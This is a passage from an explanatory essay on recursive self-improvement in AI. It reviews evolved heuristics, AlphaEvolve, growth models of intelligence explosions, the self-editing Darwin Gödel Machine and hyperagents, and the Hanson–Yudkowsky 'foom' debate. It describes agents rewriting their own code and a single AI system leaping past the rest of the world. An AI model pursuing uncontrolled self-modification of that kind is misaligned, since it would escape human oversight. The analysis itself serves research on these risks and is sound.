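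Yet the best heuristic evolved from the blind heuristic is also a variant of FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised FF, which is widely used. The prompt also included a reference to the planner's built-in tools, which include ready-made structures for relaxed problems and for the ways each variable can change. The main families of evolved heuristic correspond to those structures. The search therefore had a good deal of planning research to draw on, even though it started from an empty program.

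The evolved variant adds two penalties to FF's estimate. The first is one point each time the relaxed plan changes a variable it has already changed, or two if the goal mentions that variable. The second is the estimated cost of each unmet goal on its own, capped at FF's total. Here is the effect on the earlier example, in which a truck at A must deliver a package to B and return:

| Situation | FF's estimate | Evolved heuristic's estimate |
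|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 8 |
| Package loaded, truck still at A | 2 | 4 |
| Truck at B, package left behind at A | 3 | 9 |
| Truck at B with the package inside | 2 | 4 |

The new estimates are further from the true distances, but they separate the good first move from the bad one more clearly, by 4 to 9 instead of 2 to 3. They don't help with the next move, because driving the loaded truck to B leaves the new estimate unchanged too.

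Training scores levelled off a little above 0.6 out of 1, with improvements becoming rarer towards the end of the runs but not stopping. The slowdown was partly accidental, because the researchers ran out of model credits midway and had to finish on busier computers, which lowered any score that depended on speed. More reasoning by the models increased the share of programs that worked first time from 73 to 83 per cent, but the working programs were no better.

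A high training score also did not reliably predict how well a heuristic generalised. The highest training score, 0.64, came from a run with an earlier configuration, and its heuristic solved only 306 of the test tasks, fewer than a heuristic that just counts unmet goals.

### Bin packing beyond the training data

The evidence from bin packing is much less favourable. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved heuristics with five hand-written ones on 6,064 problems from 12 data sets. Three of the evolved heuristics came from FunSearch and two from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a similar system.

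FunSearch evolved one of its heuristics on items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve similar to those found in many real scheduling problems. On 5,000-item problems of the same kind, this heuristic used 0.69 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 4.14 per cent for Best Fit. Over the 12 data sets, it averaged 113.21 per cent more bins than the minimum, or more than twice as many as necessary, against 5.85 per cent for Best Fit. It came last on every data set, including one that used a Weibull distribution with different settings.

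Best Fit ranked first overall and came first or tied for first on 10 of the 12 data sets. Evolved heuristics came first on the other two. One of FunSearch's other heuristics, FS1, ranked second overall, so an evolved heuristic is not necessarily fragile.

Sim and colleagues also tried tuning the numbers in the evolved heuristics. This made little difference to the heuristics' results across the benchmark, and the researchers suggest that no amount of tuning would fix such specialised rules. Their experiment doesn't quite support that, because they tuned each heuristic on the kind of data it had evolved on and didn't test whether retuning for new data would help.

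Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the heuristics were doing. FS1 evolved on items of 20 to 100 units and bins that hold 150. Although its code looks complicated, in practice it follows a simple rule. It puts an item in a bin if that would leave 7 units or less free, and otherwise uses a bin that would still have more than 21 units free, so it never leaves a gap between those sizes.

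Suppose an item of 60 arrives, and the only open bin has 75 units left. Best Fit puts the item there and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because none is smaller than 20. FS1 starts a new bin and keeps the 75 units for an item that fits them better. With 500 items, this saves about 2 per cent of the bins. With fewer than 90, Best Fit uses fewer bins on average, because the items run out before good fits arrive for the bins FS1 has kept open.

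The rule therefore depends on having many items and hardly any small ones. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic relies on the same two facts. Herrmann and Pallez, both scheduling experts, could not interpret its code by reading it and had to run it and compare its choices with those of a simpler rule. Its behaviour depends on a threshold of about 20 units that appears nowhere in the program.

They then wrote the idea as a rule with two adjustable numbers, the largest gap that counts as a tight fit and the smallest gap worth keeping open. On the kind of data FS1 was evolved for, the rule used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FS1 and 2.71 per cent fewer than Best Fit. When Herrmann and Pallez retuned the two numbers for other distributions, the rule beat all the evolved heuristics on those as well. Tuning takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for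 a FunSearch run.

That comparison favours the hand-written rule, since nobody retuned the evolved ones. The researchers also started with an advantage, which they acknowledge, in knowing that something better than Best Fit existed. But their result does show that the form of the rule works wherever there are many items and few small ones, while the right thresholds change with the data.

This may also help explain FS1's good ranking. Its thresholds are fixed at 7 and 21 units, and several of the 12 data sets have bins that hold 10,000 units or more. Almost any placement in those bins leaves more than 21 units free, so FS1 behaves much like First Fit, which is a good general rule.

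### Evolving for breadth

Averaging the scores can weaken the obvious remedy of adding more varied problems to the acceptance test. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Performance* that a search guided by the average will favour whichever problems are most common or easiest to improve. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary problems and 10 unusual ones. One new heuristic improves the score on each ordinary problem by 2 points, for a total of 180, and another improves the score on each unusual problem by 10 points, for a total of 100. A system that adds up the gains will choose the first.

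Their method, DyCA, groups problems by how well different heuristics do on them and gives each group equal weight. The first heuristic then scores 180/90 = 2 and the second 100/10 = 10, so the second wins. The groups come from results the search has already collected, so nobody has to define in advance what makes a problem unusual. Compared with earlier methods across four design tasks, DyCA improved results on the worst-served problems by an average of 15.2 per cent and overall results by 7.1 per cent.

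Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, tested heuristics on problems with new combinations of constraints. They used one set of problems about routing delivery vehicles and another about scheduling jobs on machines. Each set had four optional constraints, such as delivery time windows or a limit on route length. In each set, they trained their system, MECo, on the four problems with a single constraint and tested it on the other 12, which had several constraints or none.

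MECo first evolves a separate population of heuristics for each training problem. It then pairs populations whose heuristics do fairly well on each other's problems, prompts the model to combine their best programs, and scores the offspring on both problems. It can pair the offspring again to produce heuristics that handle three or four constraints at once. It finally keeps four heuristics with complementary strengths.

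This table shows how much the evolved heuristics reduced the average objective value compared with a simple hand-written rule. The rule picks the nearest feasible customer in routing and the earliest finishing time in scheduling.

| System | Routing, training problems | Routing, unseen problems | Scheduling, training problems | Scheduling, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 3.9% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
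| MECo | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

EoH lost most of its advantage when the constraints changed, while MECo kept most or all of its advantage. MECo's margin over the strongest rival system was smaller. On unseen problems, its average cost was 22.11 against the rival's 22.55 in routing, and 1,474.4 against 1,487.3 in scheduling. Each figure averages only three runs, and the routing results varied between runs by about as much as the gap between the two systems.

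Three features of the evaluation also favoured MECo. The results count only the best of its four heuristics on each variant, and finding the best one requires trying all four. Hand-written code blocked any move that broke a constraint, so the heuristics did not need rules for which moves were legal. Every unseen problem was a new combination of familiar parts, and no heuristic for routing vehicles was tested on scheduling machines.

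*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps many narrow heuristics. Its archive is a map of problem types, sorted by features such as how the distances between cities vary. Each cell holds the best heuristic for that type, up to three example problems and notes on what works there. The system also evolves its test problems. It takes two heuristics and searches for problems on which the first does much better than the second, then for problems on which the second does much better. These problems fill new cells and expose weaknesses for the next round of heuristics to fix.

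The researchers trained on travelling-salesman problems with 50 cities and tested on both that size and larger ones. The table shows how much longer each route is than the best known route, as a percentage. For the evolved systems, it uses the best result from five heuristics on each problem.

| Cities | Hand-written greedy rule | PathWise | EoH-S | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.88% | 5.61% | 5.51% | 5.03% |
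| 100 | 25.28% | 8.62% | 10.33% | 7.93% |
| 200 | 27.84% | 14.27% | 14.05% | 10.96% |

All the evolved systems did worse as the problems grew, but MOSAIC's performance fell least. The contrast was sharper on the knapsack problem, in which a program chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. After training with 100 items, PathWise beat the hand-written rule at that size, with a gap of 0.195 per cent against 0.259. With 500 items it did much worse than the rule, at 0.266 per cent against 0.135. MOSAIC stayed ahead of the rule, at 0.118 per cent, when it had five heuristics to choose from, but fell behind with three.

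Removing parts of MOSAIC gives some idea of which ones mattered. The full system's average gap in these tests was 9.57 per cent. The gap rose to 10.24 per cent without the evolved problems and to 13.12 per cent without the map, an archive that rewarded success on each type of problem separately. The map was therefore more useful than the varied problems. Without it, a heuristic survived only if it did well on average, so the system discarded specialists before it could use them.

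### A general model and a narrow program

These results suggest that how widely a heuristic works depends on what its acceptance test covers and what the program can take into account. FunSearch tested its Weibull heuristic on five problems of one kind, and the best-scoring heuristic exploited the peculiarities of that kind. Gestrin and Seipp used a hundred problems from ten domains, so a trick that worked in only one domain could add little to the total score.

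The form of the program limits how far a heuristic can adapt. FunSearch's bin-packing function isn't given the sizes of earlier items, so it can't directly estimate how small items tend to be, and the right threshold has to be in the code from the start. A planning heuristic can calculate what it needs from the problem's description, as FF does. Testing on a wider range of problems would not fully make up for missing information, since the search could only settle on a compromise threshold. Extra information would not help either if the test never rewarded the program for using it. Gestrin and Seipp had both a broad test and the extra information, so we can't tell from their experiment which contributed more.

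The language model that writes these programs is far more general than any of them. One model wrote both the cap-set and the bin-packing functions for FunSearch, though neither function is useful for the other's problem. Better models write better heuristics. When Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average objective value on unseen scheduling problems fell from 1,474.4 to 1,435.8 (lower is better), a larger gain than MECo's lead over the strongest competing method.

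Better language models may improve heuristics more when people design less of the system around them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, ran four systems with ten language models each and measured how steeply results improved as the models got better. Their own system, SimpleEvol, has no population and no fixed types of edit. The model revises one heuristic at a time and can consult the best version so far and a summary of earlier attempts. On the travelling-salesman problem, the slope of improvement was 2.19 for SimpleEvol, 1.82 for FunSearch and 0.82 for ReEvo, a more elaborate system.

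Sutton's bitter lesson would predict this, but four systems are a small sample, and the researchers designed both the measure and the system that came out best. Some structure was still essential. With a small model, SimpleEvol's average gap on 50-city problems rose from 10.0 to 14.6 per cent when it no longer had access to its best version so far. People also supplied the problem, the evaluator and the solver that the heuristic plugs into.

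If a run costs tens of dollars, it matters less that a heuristic is narrow, because a developer can evolve a new one for each kind of problem. The loop that evolves heuristics carries over only to problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. These include improving code that runs during AI training, which DeepMind has done with AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch.

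## When an improvement speeds up the next one

A gain can compound only if the improved part helps to make further improvements. Many gains fail this condition, and some help only once. For gains to keep compounding, the improved part must also account for much of the work of making improvements, and the returns to further work must not fall too fast.

### Bonds, compilers and self-play

A hand-written chess evaluation is of almost no use in writing its successor. After Stockfish's volunteers added a good new term, they still had to think of the next one themselves, and they did so no faster than before. The old evaluation later helped train the neural network that replaced it, but people designed that network.

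An optimising compiler can speed itself up, but only once. It translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A compiler is also a program, so its developers can run it on its own source code. Suppose this cuts the time it takes to compile a large project from 100 seconds to 60. If the developers then run the faster compiler on its source code, the time stays at 60 seconds, because the compiler applies the same rules to the same text and produces the same instructions.

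In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to buying a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year has used past income to raise future income, but only to $100,500, where it stays. If an investor instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, the investment grows by 4 per cent a year and reaches about $710,000 after 50 years.

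Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback is to imagine a sudden boost to the output and ask whether progress then speeds up. Chip engineers use computers, but he guessed that computers from ten years in the future would help Intel's engineers very little, perhaps cutting the time between doublings from eighteen months to seventeen. A commenter objected that engineers need modern computers to simulate modern chips, and Yudkowsky replied that clusters of older computers would do. Neither had figures from Intel. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, progress would clearly speed up, because chips six doublings better would let them work 64 times as fast.

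In self-play, one improvement can speed up the next within a single game such as chess. If researchers swapped a stronger network into AlphaZero halfway through training, the search would find better moves, and the next version would learn from better games. The choice of moves also depends heavily on the network. But self-play cannot improve beyond perfect play, and it never changes its own search procedure or learning rule.

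### How much of the work a gain covers

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so it soon limits the speed of the whole project.

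| Share of the work, p | Part becomes 2 times faster | Part becomes 10 times faster | Part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

AlphaEvolve is a good case to apply this to because its improvements helped train the models behind it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that resembles FunSearch but can revise a whole codebase instead of a single function, using Google's Gemini models to propose the changes.

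One of its heuristics assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This is a form of bin packing with two limits, because a machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, or the reverse. The heuristic gives each available machine the score

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, and scores about −4.9. The scheduler prefers the first, where the job uses both resources in proportion. Two such jobs on the second machine would take all its free cores and leave 48 gigabytes of memory that no other job could use.

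Novikov and colleagues tested the heuristic on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google then adopted it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The heuristic suits Google's mix of jobs and machines and might do badly elsewhere, but that doesn't reduce its value to Google's AI research. The gain resembles Yudkowsky's bond because it stays small and constant for as long as the heuristic is in use.

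AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The heuristic it found for dividing large matrices into blocks made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. We can estimate the kernel's original share of the training time with Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 per cent, of its own time. If that saving is 1 per cent of the total training time, the kernel originally took about 0.01/0.19, or roughly 5 per cent. This is only an illustration, because Novikov and colleagues don't report the kernel's share, and both of their figures are rounded.

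On that estimate, a kernel that took no time would make training only about 5 or 6 per cent faster. A second 23 per cent improvement would save less than the first, about 0.8 per cent of the remaining training time, because the kernel would already account for a smaller share of that time. To keep improving training at the same rate, AlphaEvolve would have to find gains in many parts of the training process.

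AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel used in finished models by 32 per cent. It also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months of engineering work to days of automated experiments. This is a very large speed-up, but only of a small part of the research. If such work took 2 per cent of the engineers' time and became 30 times faster, their work as a whole would go about 2 per cent faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and that it found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

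### When gains bring further gains

Suppose that each gain makes the next round of work easier and so brings k further gains of the same size. One initial gain leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on:

total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The same arithmetic applies to an epidemic, where k is the number of people each patient infects.

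| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

A process can therefore speed up its own improvement and still gain very little from doing so. Yudkowsky thought this was true of EURISKO, whose discoveries led to few further discoveries. For the Gemini kernel, suppose that Google's researchers would otherwise make the next model 20 per cent more efficient, and that training 1 per cent faster lets them do 1 per cent more work in the same time. They would gain an extra 0.2 percentage points, so k would be 0.2, and the original 1 per cent gain would eventually grow to 1.25 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because training is only part of their work.

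In practice, k is unlikely to stay constant, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. If k starts at 1.2 and falls by 10% each round, the gains grow for two rounds and then start to shrink. A process that is speeding up now may therefore slow down later.

The series also counts each gain's effect only on the next round. That suits a trick that soon becomes obsolete, but a faster kernel may help train several generations of AI models. Accounting for such lasting gains requires a mathematical model in which they accumulate.

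### The research model

Economists have such a model. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to study economic growth, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how researchers have applied it to AI:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the software, measured by how much AI work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers.
- dA/dt is how fast A rises.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
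- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after the software has doubled, the same effort brings only 71 per cent of the percentage growth it brought before.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives

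growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. In other words, the extra research effort must more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones go as follows:

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
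| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The threshold concerns percentage growth. In the last column, percentage growth slows, but the software still becomes about 1,000 times more efficient in 30 years, and the absolute gain is larger each year. These diminishing returns rule out an explosion but still allow a great deal of progress.

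In the λ = 0.8 column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 64 months. Forethought points out that this depends on the model treating improvement as continuous. Each round of improvement actually takes time, whether seconds to revise the code around a model, months to train a new model or decades to develop a new way of making chips. If that time has a minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any period, and growth stays finite even if it is faster than exponential. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's own loop, from one version to the next, takes "on the order of months", and they call its gains moderate.

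The model doesn't determine whether λ is greater than β, so researchers have looked for evidence in other kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the ratio r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they measured effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran, and converted each Elo gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect.

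Their estimate of r for Stockfish was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, a doubling of effort supports a 78 per cent rise in efficiency (a factor of 2^0.83) before growth falls below its old rate. Software that did its own research would therefore improve at a slowing rate, because a 78 per cent improvement would supply only 78 per cent more effort when it needed 100 per cent more. But the true value could easily be above 1, which is little more than one standard error away.

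Median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver were all above 1. These estimates are even less certain, because each depends on a single average growth rate. A well-known estimate for the US economy is about 0.32. Software therefore seems too close to the threshold for the data to show which side it is on. Stockfish is also only an analogy, because it shows how fast returns fell for human developers, and a chess program does not do the developers' work.

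The calculation also assumes that research requires only cognitive work. AI researchers also run experiments, and some of these may need just as much computing power even when software becomes more efficient. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore makes research effort depend on both cognitive work and computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that effort is the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, doubling the cognitive work raises effort by only 41 per cent, and growth accelerates only if half of λ is greater than β. In the λ = 0.8 example, half of λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so growth would slow down.

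### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improved parts of a process that people ran, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits the program that does the improving. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that a change would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that the DGM replaced the proof with a test.

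Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. The agent's code could change but the model could not. Each iteration had four steps:

1. The DGM picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.
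3. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks and, if it did well enough, 50 more. The strongest ones attempted 200.
4. If the new agent could still edit code, it went into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

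Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, however good its descendants became. This comes close to Yudkowsky's test, since it shows what happens when better agents can't help with the next improvement. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full DGM kept improving. The difference is good evidence that some of the full DGM's gains compounded.

The best agents also worked with other models and on other tasks.

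| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as one evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, perhaps because most Polyglot tasks involve writing a single file, while SWE-bench tasks may require changes to several. An agent evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages. These gains carried over much better than FunSearch's bin-packing rule, probably because better ways of editing files are useful in almost any software project.

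All these tasks still involve programming, and so does editing an agent's code. That overlap allowed gains to compound. If a DGM evolved agents to write poetry, there would be no reason to expect it to get better at changing its own code. People also set the tests, the rules for the archive and the way the DGM chose parents, and these stayed fixed throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

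Later systems changed some of these fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two such systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, so it can identify a promising agent whose own score is poor. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing.

### An editable improver

The DGM also had a less obvious fixed part, a hand-written procedure that turned each agent's test results into an instruction about what to improve. This procedure was designed for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

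The researchers ran it on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. On test tasks, the paper review score rose from 0 to 0.71 and the robotics score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the original meta agent made all the changes, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21.

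The starting score of zero exaggerates the progress in paper review. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and the model may already have been able to judge papers. A DGM whose instructions people had rewritten for these tasks scored 0.59 and 0.35. The hyperagents did not need that customising by hand, but their lead over this DGM was not statistically significant.

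Zhang and colleagues then tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them 50 iterations to produce an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The meta agent could not change during this test, so any advantage had to come from what it had learned before.

| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in grading score |
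|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |
| Both, from the customised DGM | 0.00 |

The meta agents' ability to make improvements carried over to the new subject, although the task agents were of little use there. The meta agents had learned to keep records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong, which are useful habits whatever the task. One meta agent noted that its last change had led the paper reviewer to accept 94 per cent of papers, and planned a correction. Here too the agents started at zero because the format was wrong, so the test partly measures whether a meta agent could find and fix that fault.

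The advantage nearly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could also change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced hyperagents had already reached 0.63 after 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent, so running four times as many iterations and letting the meta agent change added almost nothing.

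A hyperagent that started from a human-built grader raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder to make at higher scores, and say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The fixed language model probably also limited the gains. Forethought expects a similar limit for any agent that can redesign only the code around its model, because that code is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

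The DGM paper suggests letting the DGM rewrite the script that trains its model. That would remove this limit but make the loop much slower. The DGM made 80 new agents in about two weeks, or one every four hours, because it never had to train a model. If every change required training a new large model, each test could take weeks or months and use far more computing power.

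## How far these limits constrain recursive self-improvement

Programs that improved themselves with heuristics have mostly worked in narrow areas and then run out of improvements. Some researchers conclude that any self-improving AI will do the same. Their argument has three steps:

1. Heuristic programs that tried to improve themselves stayed narrow and stopped making progress.
2. They stopped for reasons that apply to every self-improving program.
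3. A self-improving AI will therefore also stop, probably at a low level.

EURISKO's record supports the first step, and few people dispute it. The disagreement is about the second.

### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, according to Hall, many researchers in AI and cognitive science called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, but later attempts had failed in one of two ways. Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area that someone had defined for them. Others had a general design but "learned" only when someone programmed them. Critics cite AM and EURISKO most often, although Hall thinks they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

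Hall accepts that the claim is true of many particular machines but doubts that it holds for all possible ones. He also gives an argument for it based on animals. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People may have a similar limit at a higher level. Even if they could build an AI equal to themselves, that AI might only be able to build another equal, and the chain would never rise above the human level.

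Hall counters with examples of processes that kept going. Evolution faces much the same problem as AM, because each new structure increases the number of possible next steps. By that reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that something keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it. He gives more weight to the scientific community, his example of improvement without limit, because individual scientists forget and die but their successors build on what they learned.

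Evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that every such process stops early. But it took billions of years and vast populations, so it isn't evidence that such a process can be fast. Hall didn't expect fast improvement either, and thought that open-ended improvement would require a community of AIs as capable as research scientists.

Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Nineteen years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Hall had extrapolated from decades of failure, and the bootstrap argument relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

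### Hanson and Chollet

The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument that doesn't depend on failed programs. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a few innovations bring large gains, but most of the value usually comes from many small ones, which people find through detailed practice. One big idea can transform a single firm's product but makes little difference to a whole nation. If a nation made 1,000 equally valuable products and an invention doubled the value of one of them, total output would rise by 0.1 per cent.

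Hanson thinks an AI with near-human ability at almost every kind of mental work would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a firm's. He therefore expects it to come from many teams that share their tools, with none far ahead of the rest. On this view, EURISKO was narrow because small programs generally are, and a cleverer way of editing heuristics would not have supplied the missing content. Hanson doesn't rule out a sudden leap by one small team, but he asks people who expect one to compile data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI innovation are unusually broad and large.

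In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He held that a mind is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, and that most of what people can do comes from the tools, language and knowledge of their civilisation, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he judged its progress to be roughly steady, even though the effort going into it has grown exponentially.

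Chollet's claim that all intelligence is specialised draws on the No Free Lunch theorem, which is a poor guide to real problems. His point about civilisation is stronger, but it applies less to an AI that has already learned from much of what people have written.

Hall and Chollet both use science as evidence, but Hall sees exponential growth driven by positive feedback, while Chollet sees steady output that takes ever more effort. They disagree partly because they count different things as output. If the number of scientists doubles every 20 years and discoveries arrive at a constant rate, each scientist's contribution halves every 20 years, though total knowledge keeps growing.

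We also can't learn from the history of science what happens when discoveries improve the researchers themselves. Scientists have gained better instruments, but their brains have hardly changed, and each new scientist takes decades to educate. A company can run as many copies of a trained AI as its computers can handle. Chollet's evidence therefore gives us good reason to expect ideas to get harder to find, but it is weak evidence about what happens when each discovery also adds to the supply of researchers.

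### A fault in the design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", agrees that programs like EURISKO had to stop improving. Yudkowsky (1999) explained why in *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, a mailing-list post about a simpler self-improving program called "doctor-patient". Such a program has a limited set of heuristics, which apply to a limited set of problems and can make a limited set of improvements. Once it has made them, it may improve faster, but not in new ways.

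Yudkowsky blamed three features of doctor-patient's design. First, the program didn't scale. Faster hardware improved Deep Blue's play, but it would only have let doctor-patient reach the same results sooner. Second, its heuristics were not general enough. Third, the part that made the improvements was too similar to the part it was improving, and both were too simple. He proposed a design with many specialised modules, whose combined intelligence would redesign one module at a time.

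If the fault lies in the design, the second step of the bootstrap argument fails, because another design might not have that fault. This doesn't show that any particular alternative would work, and Yudkowsky had only a proposal. But his criticisms fit today's language models poorly, since these models improve with more computing power and work across many subjects. A model that speeds up a piece of training code is also very different from the code it changes.

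In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that when a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, its progress should either level off or accelerate explosively. Steady improvement between these extremes would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

The objection to this is that ordinary negative feedback often produces a middle course, in which progress neither stops nor explodes. Suppose that people and new computers would improve some software by 20 per cent a year without its help, and that each gain brings a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, progress settles at 40 per cent a year. It also settles at a steady rate for any other k below 1, which covers a wide range of cases. Yudkowsky's fine balance is necessary only if the system has to keep up a steady pace with no outside help.

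### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in 2008, and in 2017 they disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero meant for "foom", their word for one AI system suddenly leaping past the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to hinder rapid gains. AlphaGo Zero played better after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go.

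Yudkowsky also concluded that one laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, without buying specialised components from many other companies. He further concluded that computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, even though the program was not redesigning itself. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. His emphasis had changed since 1999, when he wrote that thinking about general things takes "lots of special-purpose code".

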